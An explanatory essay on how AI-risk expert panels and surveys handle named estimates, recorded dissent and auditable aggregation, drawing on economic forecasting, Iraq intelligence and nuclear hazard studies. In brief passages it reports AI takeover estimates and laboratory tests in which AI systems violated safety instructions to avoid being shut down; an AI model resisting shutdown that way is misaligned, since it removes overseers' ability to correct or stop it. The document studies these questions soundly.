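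When an estimate has a name attached, readers can at least ask that person about it. In an online discussion of the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, a reader asked one researcher for his probability of human extinction within ten years. He instead gave a 35% chance of an AI takeover in that time, and mostly agreed with a colleague's estimates of what would follow. The colleague put the chance of literal extinction within 300 years after a takeover at about 25%. Multiplying the two gives roughly 9%, and the probability of extinction within ten years must be lower because the colleague's estimate covers a much longer period. Recording the researcher's probability of extinction within ten years as 35% would therefore overstate it by a factor of at least four.

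Names also let readers identify an expert's interests, but not how to correct for them. The Clark Center's column mentions cynics who suspect that AI companies talk up the power of their technology ahead of share sales. If the cynics are right, readers should discount the 10–25% that Grey and Segerie list for Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. But Andreessen also has money in AI companies, and his estimate is zero. An investor could overstate the risk to make the public think that AI is powerful, or understate it to make legislators think that AI is harmless.

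Nobody can score these estimates yet, so people score the same individuals on other predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 prominent predictions. Five had been settled by August, and the site counted one of them as correct. The misses included Hinton's warning that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, which are likely to be bolder than most. A mistake about radiologists is also weak evidence of whether 10–20% is a sensible estimate of doom.

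Short-term forecasts may be more useful for judging someone's timeline. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores for 2025 than those who expected it later. Their benchmark forecasts therefore partly tested their wider views, although a person can also expect human-level AI late because they think benchmarks measure the wrong thing.

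### What names do to forecasts

Economists have studied named forecasts for decades because banks and consultancies publish them to win clients. Lamont, who once worked for a forecasting firm, told The University of Chicago Magazine that forecasters are paid for their reputation. In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, he tested whether they use their forecasts to manage it. According to the magazine, he used two decades of year-end forecasts from *Business Week*, in which dozens of economists and econometric models predicted unemployment, output and other figures for the coming year. As forecasters became older and more established, their forecasts moved further from everyone else's and became significantly less accurate.

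*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) ran Lamont's test on the Philadelphia Fed's anonymous survey, and its results contradicted his. That fits the idea that names cause the extreme forecasts, and it is the closest evidence here to a comparison of named and anonymous answers. But forecasters were not randomly assigned to the two surveys, which may differ in other ways. The *Wall Street Journal* also printed its forecasters' names, but Mitchell and Pearce's *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* did not confirm the effect of age there. It did find signs that independent forecasters made more radical predictions than those employed by financial institutions.

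In a model by Laster, Bennett and Geoum, a forecaster might choose to stand out because employers pay for publicity as well as accuracy. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that growth has a 60% chance of being 2%, and a 20% chance each of being 1% or 3%. Whoever is right gets the publicity, and shares it equally with anyone who gave the same forecast. If nine of them say 2%, the tenth can expect 6% of the publicity by joining them (a 60% chance of a tenth share), or 20% by saying 3% (a 20% chance of all of it). The incentive to switch disappears only when about six say 2%, two say 1% and two say 3%, since each can then expect 10%. The panel would appear to disagree, although all ten believe the same thing.

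Laster and colleagues checked the idea against twenty years of growth forecasts in Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a survey that names its contributors. The consensus was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, yet many regularly strayed far from it. The distance varied by industry, consistent with the model's prediction that forecasters whose pay depends most on publicity stray furthest. People who give P(doom) figures in interviews may have an even stronger incentive to stray, because a striking number attracts attention immediately and won't be checked against an outcome the next year.

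Reputation can also pull forecasters together. Someone who alone predicts a recession and is wrong looks foolish, while someone who misses one along with everyone else doesn't stand out. *Do US Macroeconomic Forecasters Exaggerate their Differences?* (Clements, 2015) tests for both patterns by comparing each forecast with the consensus and then with the outcome. An honest median forecast should turn out too high about half the time, whether it was above or below the consensus. If the forecasts above the consensus are too high 60% of the time, forecasters seem to be exaggerating their differences, whereas if the rate is only 40%, they seem to be moving their forecasts toward the consensus.

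Clements found that forecasters exaggerated at most horizons and herded at the shortest one. The forecasts came from the Philadelphia Fed's anonymous survey, so removing names evidently doesn't stop the exaggeration. Some forecasters may submit the number they already sell to clients under their own name. Others may overreact to weak evidence, which would produce the same pattern even if they had no motive to stand out.

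The US Federal Reserve provides a better before-and-after comparison. For years, staff kept transcripts of its interest-rate committee's meetings without most members knowing. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the Fed agreed to release them with a five-year delay, so researchers can compare what members said before and after they knew the public would read it. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members became less willing to voice disagreement. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used software to classify what members talked about, and compared the change among newer members, who had more reputation to build, with that among experienced ones. It found signs of greater conformity but also of better preparation, and its measure of members' influence on the debate suggests that the benefit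 of better preparation outweighed the harm from conformity.

Fed committee members argue in front of a chairman and then vote, while panelists fill in a form alone, so publishing names may cause less conformity on an AI panel than it did at the Fed. The benefit could still carry over, because an expert who expects to defend an estimate of 20% in public has more reason to work out what it refers to.

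### The case for anonymity

The direction of the effect probably depends on who is answering. A tenured professor with a public position on AI has little to lose from an extreme number and may find it awkward to abandon one. A junior employee of an AI company who puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% could damage the employer and their own career. The Clark Center's column describes how statements about extinction by current and former Anthropic employees set off wide media coverage in September 2026. Colleagues who saw that coverage might well prefer to give a cautious figure or none at all.

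If experts who refuse to be named are more or less worried than the rest, requiring names will shift the panel's median even if everyone who stays answers honestly. The AI panels haven't tested this, but there are hints that it would matter. Some experts in the MIT study chose not to be named even as participants. People from the top AI labs were also under-represented in LEAP, and requiring named answers probably wouldn't attract more of them.

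Anonymity makes estimates less credible. One reader of the safety leaders survey wrote that they put little credence in anonymous AI safety "experts". Other critics said that the guests came mostly from one intellectual circle, and that the survey averaged influential thinkers with much less influential people. The organiser agreed that the guests shared much of their outlook, but defended the survey as a rough account of what they believed.

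The objection is fair if someone uses the 25% median as expert testimony, because readers can't tell whose expertise they are relying on. It is weaker if the survey is treated as a record of opinion within one community. Most of the objection is about who took part. One critic wanted to know whether the best-known opponents of the consensus were invited, and a list of participants would settle that without revealing anyone's estimate.

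### Codes in place of names

An organiser can publish the list of participants separately from their answers and give each expert a permanent code, such as "Expert 57", as the Philadelphia Fed does. The organiser would know who Expert 57 is and could let an independent reviewer check that person's qualifications and financial interests. Cooke's studies already use a similar approach.

Replacing names with codes would preserve much of what readers can learn from the AI Futures Project's record. Readers could still see that one forecaster had changed their forecast by 29 years and another by one. But they couldn't ask Expert 57 what "disempowerment" meant, or compare the answer with what the same person tells journalists. They would also have to trust the organiser's account of the person's interests. A short declaration beside each code, such as "owns shares in an AI company", would help.

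Each personal detail published with an estimate makes the expert easier to recognise. LEAP has 76 experts from the AI industry. If a fifth of them were women and a tenth of those women lived in Asia, a dataset that listed profession, gender and continent would narrow the search to one or two people. An unusual estimate, such as 46%, can also make an expert easy to find if they gave the same number in an interview. Giving each expert a permanent code increases the risk, because a reader who identifies one answer has identified all of that person's answers, including those from earlier years. Organisers could publish broad categories and rounded probabilities, and give the exact data only to reviewers who agree to keep them confidential.

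Nobody appears to have measured how publishing experts' names affects a panel's estimates of AI risk. An organiser could test this by telling a random half of the invited experts that their answers will appear under their names, and the other half that their answers will appear under a code. The comparison would have to include everyone invited, because publishing names might change the panel's median mainly by changing who agrees to answer.

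## Recording dissent from a collective conclusion

When a panel agrees on one text, members can still disagree publicly by recording a dissent, which states what they reject in the panel's conclusion and usually names them. Delphi organisers also ask outliers to explain their answers, but only to the rest of the panel.

How much readers learn from a recorded dissent depends on the panel's rules. Readers are less likely to miss a dissent in a footnote to the disputed sentence than one in an appendix, and a dissenter may state an objection more sharply than a secretary summarising it would. The rules may also require dissenters to give their reasons or, if the panel has published a number, a different number.

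### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain started a series of scientific reports on AI, now called the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and an advisory panel, whose members governments and international bodies nominate, comments on drafts. *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a statement of principles and procedures, explains what happens when the advisory panel disagrees:

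1. The Chair and the secretariat try to bring the members to a consensus.
2. If the members still disagree after meeting, the Chair decides what the text will say.
3. The members receive a near-final draft.
4. Any member who still disagrees may have that view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

The procedure gives this option to the advisory panel, but not to the writers or senior advisers. It doesn't require reasons or a rival estimate.

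The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) has a page headed "Differing views" between the Chair's closing note and the glossary. Both entries on it come from Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, the only one of the 32 panel members to use the page. The first is a concern that the report's general tone is "excessively negative" and that policymakers might conclude that the outlook is bleak whatever they do. The second is a request that future editions cover regulation and AI's effects on information, education and democracy, and it describes the lack of material on human rights assessments as a significant omission. Both entries are in the third person ("Noted concern that..."), so readers can't tell whether Seoighe chose the words.

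Seoighe objected to the tone and the coverage, not to any particular finding, so the page doesn't show which members thought that losing control of AI was likely. Yet the 75 expert contributors wrote in the conclusion that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and that experts had no consensus on how likely the worst risks were.

The procedure also asks the writers to explain disagreements in the wider field, which they do in the main text without naming anyone. On loss of control, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) describes three groups of experts. Some find it implausible, some expect it, and others see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm could be so severe. Readers can't tell how large each group is, or where any of the edition's 96 contributors stand.

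The contents page of the 2025 edition lists no section for differing views, although the 2024 procedure also covered that edition. A member could still have asked for a footnote. Seoighe remained on the panel. The missing section could mean that the new text satisfied him or only that he didn't object again.

The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists no such section in its contents either. The 2024 procedure that guaranteed members a printed dissent applied only to the first two publications. According to the 2026 edition, the advisory panel "provided technical feedback only", and the writers used reviewers' comments "where appropriate". The writers also narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left broader concerns, such as human rights, to other assessments. This narrower scope moved the series further from what Seoighe had asked for in 2024.

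The United States was on the 2025 list of countries and organisations that nominated panel members, but it isn't on the 2026 list. The new list begins with "including", so it may be incomplete. Even if it is complete, readers can't tell from an absence whether a government objected to the text or didn't take part for some other reason.

According to the disclaimer in the 2025 edition, the text doesn't represent the views of the Chair or of any particular contributor, though the Chair has ultimate responsibility for it. Readers therefore can't tell who believed a claim that turns out to be wrong.

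### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a newer United Nations body. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gave it 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. The resolution doesn't specify how they should reach a conclusion or what a member who rejects it may publish. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would have let a separate advisory council add footnotes of dissenting opinion and change the wording by a two-thirds vote, but the resolution includes neither the council nor the footnotes.

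According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments expected UN staff to give the UN's AI panel logistical support and stay out of decisions about its working procedures and content. The panel's findings also don't need UN approval, according to the UN's FAQ about the panel. The panel therefore seems free to adopt its own dissent procedure.

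The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, was the panel's first output. The panel describes its mandate as documenting scientific disagreements as well as consensus, but the report's contents page lists no section for dissents. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably they meant "unanimous"), and none of them has to endorse every point. That disclaimer would be equally accurate whether each of the 40 members rejected a different minor detail or 15 of them rejected the same finding about control of AI systems.

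Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticise this as a "smoothed broad consensus" in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, explain how it handles minority positions, and set out competing views with the basis for each. They also can't tell whether the prominence of catastrophic risk reflects a considered judgment or just who sits on the panel. Dignum did not oppose creating the panel, having served on the UN advisory body that recommended it.

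Some panel members have since spoken for themselves, at an event in New York on 21 September 2026 covered in New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). Journalists asked them about statements like one made in early September by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, who said that the people who build AI think it might kill everyone before the end of the decade. Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa, the journalist who chairs the panel with Bengio, complained that people treat AI risk either as the end of everything or as unimportant, and said the debate was turning into ideology. Bengio said that shouting doesn't help much, because other people can shout just as loudly. He wanted scientists to separate what they know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, where experts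 still disagree.

The article quotes only three of the 40 members. None of them gave a probability in it or rejected any part of the July text, whose summary warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks may lead to catastrophic outcomes. Grey and Segerie's list of personal estimates has Bengio at 20%. Like Seoighe in 2024, the three were mostly objecting to tone, and someone can dislike alarming language and still be worried about the risk. A reader could misread the headline to mean that the UN's experts think the risk is low.

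### Three dissents about Iraq

US intelligence agencies have more practice at recording dissent. In October 2002 they issued a joint, classified estimate of Iraq's weapons. According to its summary, later released as *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. Much of the nuclear case rested on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for centrifuges that enrich uranium. Three agencies dissented from parts of the estimate.

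| Agency | What it disputed | Where the dissent stood |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | That the tubes were for the nuclear programme | In brackets, straight after the majority's claim about the tubes |
| Air Force intelligence | That Iraq was building unmanned aircraft mainly to deliver chemical and biological weapons | In a separate bullet point, close to the majority's claims about the aircraft |
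| State Department's intelligence bureau | That the evidence showed a coherent effort to build a nuclear weapon | In two paragraphs at the end of the summary, with a pointer in the opening paragraph, and in an annex |

The State Department's bureau thought the tubes were more likely meant for artillery rockets, because Iraq wanted very large quantities, had tested them in ways that didn't suit centrifuges, and had made unusually little effort to hide the purchases. The majority expected a weapon between 2007 and 2009 if Iraq had to make its own nuclear material, but the bureau declined to give a timeline for work it didn't see happening. A survey that asked each agency for a year would have had to leave the bureau out or push it to give an answer it thought meaningless.

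National Journal (2006) reports that in early October 2002 President Bush received a one-page summary of the estimate stating that the Energy Department and the State Department's bureau believed the tubes were for conventional weapons. George Tenet, then director of central intelligence, told The New York Times that "alternative views were shared" with the administration.

The Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the classified estimate with the unclassified version released the same month, and found that the named dissents had been removed. Where agencies had disagreed, the public version used phrases such as "most analysts assess", and it mentioned only once why some analysts disagreed. It also left out the box listing the agencies' confidence in each judgment. The White House released excerpts with the dissents in July 2003, after the invasion. An Australian Parliament appendix reprints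 the excerpts and marks the words that were missing from the public version.

Officials also made use of the Energy Department's partial dissent. When The New York Times questioned the administration about the tubes in 2004, officials pointed out that the department had largely agreed that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme. This was accurate, but the department had rejected some of the main evidence for that conclusion.

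After the invasion, inspectors found no revived nuclear programme, so the State Department's bureau had been right to doubt the evidence. They also found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, although the agencies had expressed high confidence that Iraq had such weapons and the released excerpts contain no dissent on that point. Readers who took the absence of dissent as a sign of reliability would have been misled about these weapons.

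This is one example, and an administration arguing for war had unusual reasons to prefer the majority view. But the way the dissents disappeared is less unusual, because people who shorten a document tend to cut its qualifications first. Seoighe's dissents were on page 86. An AI panel that wants readers to see its dissents should put them in the shortest version it publishes.

### Sceptics and worriers, side by side

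A panel can also leave out the majority view and give two opposed groups equal standing. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in the field. The concerned participants were all experts. The organisers found them through the Effective Altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

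For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, in which either fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was below $1 trillion a year.

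| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Even the small changes in estimates had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between them.

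The average of the two final medians, about 10%, would describe neither group, and a combined median would be no better. If the groups' answers didn't overlap, the median of all 22 would depend only on the answers of the most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the other group, and would lie between them.

The organisers also asked participants for cruxes, meaning questions with answers by 2030 that would change their estimates. They give an example of a participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, these have to average out to the present estimate:

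0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If a participant expected the answer to a crux to move their estimate in one direction on average, they would already have a reason to change it. A good crux is therefore one whose possible answers would move the estimate a long way, whether up or down.

One of the best shared cruxes was whether METR, or a similar group, would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics tended to distrust long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would shift their views, while concerned participants would become somewhat less worried if years passed without one. But the organisers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The UN panel already cites laboratory tests in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid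 being shut down, which is relevant to the shutdown part of the question.

The groups agreed on more than their headline estimates suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They differed over what would follow, with the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future at 2045 and the sceptics' at 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI, such as a collapse in population or well-being, compared with 40% in the concerned group. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". A short dissent reading "three members consider the risk much lower" would leave out most of this agreement and the difference in expected timing.

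However, the organisers chose participants for their opposing views and put 11 on each side, so the even split doesn't show how common either view is among experts.

### Lone dissenters and silent members

Printing a dissent can make one member's view look more widely shared than it is. Seoighe was one of 32 members, but his dissent had its own page, and a reader who saw only the heading could imagine a divided panel. Printing the number of members who share each objection would help, though the count can mislead when dissenters rely on the same experts. In the dispute over the aluminium tubes, the State Department's bureau relied partly on the Energy Department's technical experts, so the two dissents were less independent than they appear.

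The silence of the other 31 members is harder to interpret. They may have agreed with the interim report, or won changes to the draft before the deadline. They may also have lacked time to read it closely, or worried that a public objection would hurt their standing with colleagues or the governments that nominated them. If members can record disagreement only by asking for a printed note, everyone who doesn't ask for one looks like a supporter.

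A panel could avoid that by asking every member to accept or reject each main finding, or to say they hadn't reviewed it. Members might then put less effort into finding wording everyone can accept, since voting against a sentence is easier than rewriting it. But the voting would take little work. The UN panel's chapter on the evidence has eight headline findings, so 40 members would cast 320 votes. Readers would then learn whether "broad consensus" on each finding meant 39 members or 25.

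## Tracing an error back to its source

A dissent shows readers what a panel member rejects, but everyone on the panel may miss a misread question or an arithmetic slip. Outsiders can find such errors only if they can retrace how the organisers got from the experts' answers to the published figure.

Suppose five experts put a risk at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 50%, and the organiser publishes only the mean, 12%. If the last expert meant to type 5%, the mean should have been 3%, but readers would have no reason to suspect an error. With all five answers, they could see that one looks odd, but they would still need that expert's written reasons to tell a typing error from a real belief.

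To audit a panel figure, an outsider needs five things:

| What the outsider needs | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|
| The exact question, with its definitions | The published text answers a different question, or the experts could have read the question in several ways |
| Each expert's answer | Typing errors, contradictions, copied answers, and a single expert who moves the whole figure |
| Each expert's reasons | A plausible number that rests on a misunderstanding, or a summary that misstates what the experts meant |
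| Each expert's weight | A result that depends on one person, or on weights that nobody can justify |
| The rule for combining the answers | Mistakes in the calculation, or a rule that the organisers chose because they liked the result |

The list doesn't include names, because a permanent code for each expert is enough for most of these checks.

Winkler, Hora and Baca (1992), in *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques*, advised the US nuclear regulator on using expert judgment about nuclear waste. They note that a group assessment saves the analyst from combining answers, but that individual assessments give a "traceable and auditable basis" for each opinion. They also recommend testing whether a clairvoyant could answer each question as worded without asking for more information. "Will AI progress be rapid by 2030?" fails this test because the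 clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as rapid.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

A question on this subject in LEAP's first survey comes much closer to passing the test. It described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. Respondents estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress.

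The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. But in their November 2025 report, Murphy and colleagues described this answer as "a 23% chance" that the world would most closely resemble that scenario. The figure appeared as a probability in three places.

A forecast of votes depends on the forecaster's view of the voters as well as of AI. If p is the probability of rapid progress, a is the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b is the share who would choose it even if it didn't, then

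expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Two experts with very different beliefs can give the same answer:

| | Chance of rapid progress (p) | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens (a) | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't (b) | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| Expert B | 25% | 80% | 4% | 23% |

Expert B thinks rapid progress is five times as likely as Expert A does, but Expert A thinks panelists are easier to impress. The expected share equals p only if every panelist will certainly be right, or if their mistakes in the two directions cancel out.

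Even an expert who understands the question has to know how the organisers will score it. Expert B foresees a 25% chance that 80% of panelists choose "rapid" and a 75% chance that 4% do. The institute used a squared penalty, under which Expert B's best answer is 23%. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, the best answer would be 4%. Few people are likely to work this out in the middle of a long survey, and at least one superforecaster said afterwards that he had misread the question. The reported 23% therefore probably mixes answers to different questions, and no correction to the report can separate them.

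A reader found the mismatch by comparing the report's text with the questionnaire in its appendix. In a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement, the reader explained that a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Another reader told the organisers about the mismatch, and they had corrected both the report and the announcement by about three weeks after the release. The announcement now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists "will say" the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

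The individual forecasts could not have exposed this error, because their median was 20% and they would have looked just as plausible when read as probabilities. The reader needed the question, which the organisers had printed in full. The claim also hasn't been corrected everywhere it was repeated. An automatic summary in the comments on the announcement still gives experts' view as "only a 23% chance" of very rapid progress by 2030.

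A smaller problem is that the first release and the questionnaire describe the slow scenario differently. The first release said progress would "plateau at close-to-current levels". In the questionnaire, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours in 2025, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. One critic thought this was far too much progress for the slowest option. One of the report's authors replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived, and that someone who expected even less progress could still choose it as the best match. Readers need the full description to judge whether "plateau" was a fair word.

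The organisers defended asking about votes, which anyone can count. A direct forecast would be hard to score because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Co-author Ezra Karger added that the question is useful even with an expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens, because that expert can still forecast what colleagues will say.

The scoring argument is good, but Experts A and B show that readers can't separate an expert's view about AI from their view about the panel when the survey asks for only one answer. The survey could also have asked for each expert's own probability, even though nobody could score it. Or it could have asked for the probability that most panelists would choose "rapid". Experts A and B would then have answered 5% and 25%, because each expects most panelists to choose "rapid" only if it happens. The Forecasting Research Institute used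 this form in LEAP's eighth survey, which asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence had arrived.

Karger also argued that the mistake had little effect on the report's conclusions, since each of the five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. This is mostly fair. The 23% supported the finding that experts expected slower progress than the heads of AI companies did, but other forecasts supported it too. For example, the median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, while Elon Musk had endorsed a prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs by then. However, the experts' probability of rapid progress is still unknown.

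### Odd answers in a cyber risk study

In SaferAI's 2025 study of ransomware, by contrast, the individual answers revealed possible mistakes. The nine experts first saw a baseline value for each part of an attack, which assumed that AI gave attackers negligible help. They then estimated how that value would change if attackers had AI that could complete each test task. Murray and colleagues found that one expert had given a number three times lower than the baseline, apparently having ignored it. Another had given the same answer for every task connected with one part of the attack, although the harder tasks represented more capable AI.

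Neither answer is certainly wrong. An expert could believe that one part of an attack doesn't depend on how capable the AI is, and might even have a reason to expect a value below the baseline. The organisers can check the expert's written reasons and, if the expert didn't mention the baseline there, ask about it.

A group average would have hidden both cases. Suppose eight experts think that AI will double the number of attackers, and a ninth overlooks the baseline and gives an estimate that is a third of it. The mean falls from 2 times the baseline to about 1.8 times, which nobody would find suspicious.

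Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts were less sure of themselves when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and the distance of the expert's best guesses from the group's mean. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. An expert with a low correlation may be giving narrow ranges around unusual answers, which is worth a question from the organisers. The unusual expert may still be right, though, and Murray and colleagues point out that all the experts could be far from the truth.

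A computer can do some of this checking. The study also used AI models as simulated experts, and their estimates of how much AI would help attackers sometimes fell when the imagined AI could complete a harder task. That was a contradiction, because the instructions said that this AI could complete all the easier tasks too. Organisers could screen every answer for such contradictions before combining them, but the screen would miss the human expert who repeated one answer, because that expert's estimates never fell.

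### What "bullish" left out

Organisers can mislead readers about what the experts meant even when they ask a clear question and report the right medians. In its fifth survey, published in February 2026, LEAP asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on the ForecastBench benchmark. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In its blog post, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group on automated forecasting progress".

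Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected to that description. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and companies, so it has an interest in how people compare superforecasters with machines. But it supports its objection with a passage from the full LEAP report that the blog post left out. According to the passage, many forecasters thought that AI did well on questions with plenty of data, such as weather and sports, but struggled with geopolitical judgment. Others warned that the human score dated from 2024 and that AI systems got many attempts to beat it. One respondent wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed.

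The full passage supports part of the complaint. Superforecasters who expect an early win because the test favours machines are criticising the benchmark, but "bullish" makes them sound impressed by AI. However, the blog post said that the significance of the milestone "is debated", and Good Judgment doesn't dispute the dates.

Good Judgment also had to choose what to quote. It presents the superforecasters as sceptical of the benchmark, but one of those it quotes thought that beating the group's median would require excellent calibration and that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard". Readers can't tell from a few quotations how common either view was. They would need to see each superforecaster's reasons beside their predicted date. They could then count how many of those who expected an early win attributed it to the design of the test.

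The argument resumed in July, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute cautioned that the comparison relied on statistical extrapolation from the superforecasters' 2024 forecasts, a method that grows less reliable over time, and planned to collect new forecasts in the autumn. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the superforecasters had worked largely alone in 2024 and rarely updated their forecasts, which isn't how they normally work.

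It also cited the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices the model was given. An accuracy score would not reveal this, because a model that copies a good market gets a good score. Anyone with the model's individual forecasts and the market prices can check for copying, but Good Judgment complained that nobody had done so for the new top-ranked systems.

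### Two answers for the same nuclear sites

In the 1980s, two large studies estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did one for the US nuclear regulator, and the Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body, did the other. Both studies estimated the probability that shaking at a site would exceed a given strength within a given period, which engineers use to decide what a plant must withstand. Both relied on several experts, and their results differed for the same sites. Large earthquakes are rare in the region, so the experts had little data and interpreted it differently.

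The regulator, the industry's institute and the US Department of Energy later sponsored a review by the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). In *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998), its members conclude that differences between such studies commonly come from how the organisers ran them rather than from the earth science. They don't attribute the gap to any single expert.

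A review of the earlier studies found several faults. Some sponsors had fixed an inflexible rule for combining the experts' answers before the work began. The experts had too few face-to-face discussions, and organisers sometimes asked the same people to defend their own models and to judge everyone's. Responsibility for the final result was spread among too many people, and some experts complained that the way their answers were combined was a "black box".

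The weights could also be a problem. Klügel (2005), in *Expert Judgement Methods*, criticises the early 1984 version of the Livermore study for asking experts to weight themselves on each question. A high weight is a kind of reward, so experts had no incentive to rate themselves honestly. An outsider could see that one expert had twice the weight of another and still have no way to check whether the difference was justified.

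The committee described an expert in an earlier study who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity would strike throughout the northeastern United States, though it didn't blame the gap on one person. If an organiser gives five experts equal weight, one expert's certainty makes the panel's average probability at least 20%, even if the other four say zero.

If the organiser alone decides to give such an expert less weight, the organiser's opinion replaces the expert's. The committee's solution was to have the panel represent the whole community of informed scientists, not just its own members. The organiser asks the panel how many other specialists would support the unusual view. If everyone, including the outlier, agrees that about one in a hundred would, the organiser can give the view a weight of 1% instead of 20%. The committee counts experts as outliers only if their answer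 is far from everyone else's and they can't support it with data or reasoning that the others find solid, so the organiser needs their reasons as well as their answer.

For the most complex and controversial studies, the committee recommended putting a "technical facilitator/integrator" in charge, usually a team of two or three people. In outline, the procedure works like this:

1. The integrator chooses the experts and trains them to express their beliefs as probabilities.
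2. Specialists present the models they favour. The panel members question them and evaluate all the models, without defending their own.
3. The integrator holds workshops and individual interviews to find out whether the experts disagree about theories, data or particular values. Listeners have to explain a colleague's reasoning back to that person before anyone assumes that they have understood it.
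4. Each expert gives a personal estimate, and then an estimate of the range of views in the informed scientific community.
5. The integrator combines the estimates, with equal weights if possible, and documents and defends the result.

A major study of nuclear reactor safety had already separated advocates from judges in a similar way. Winkler and colleagues describe how an employee of a pump manufacturer testified about the pump's performance under severe stress. The employee knew things the panel didn't but had a possible conflict of interest, so the panel heard the evidence and decided how much weight to give it.

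Under SSHAC's procedure, the experts only have to agree that the final probability distribution fairly represents what informed scientists think. They don't have to agree about the hazard itself, which Budnitz and colleagues consider much harder.

The procedure makes errors easier to trace in one respect, because each expert must document an interpretation and the integrator must explain how the final figure was reached. But the integrator can also depart from a fixed formula, in which case outsiders can't reproduce the figure from the experts' answers alone. A fixed rule avoids that problem but lets one indefensible answer distort the figure. Organisers could publish both the equally weighted result and the integrator's, so readers can see how much the integrator's judgment changed the figure.

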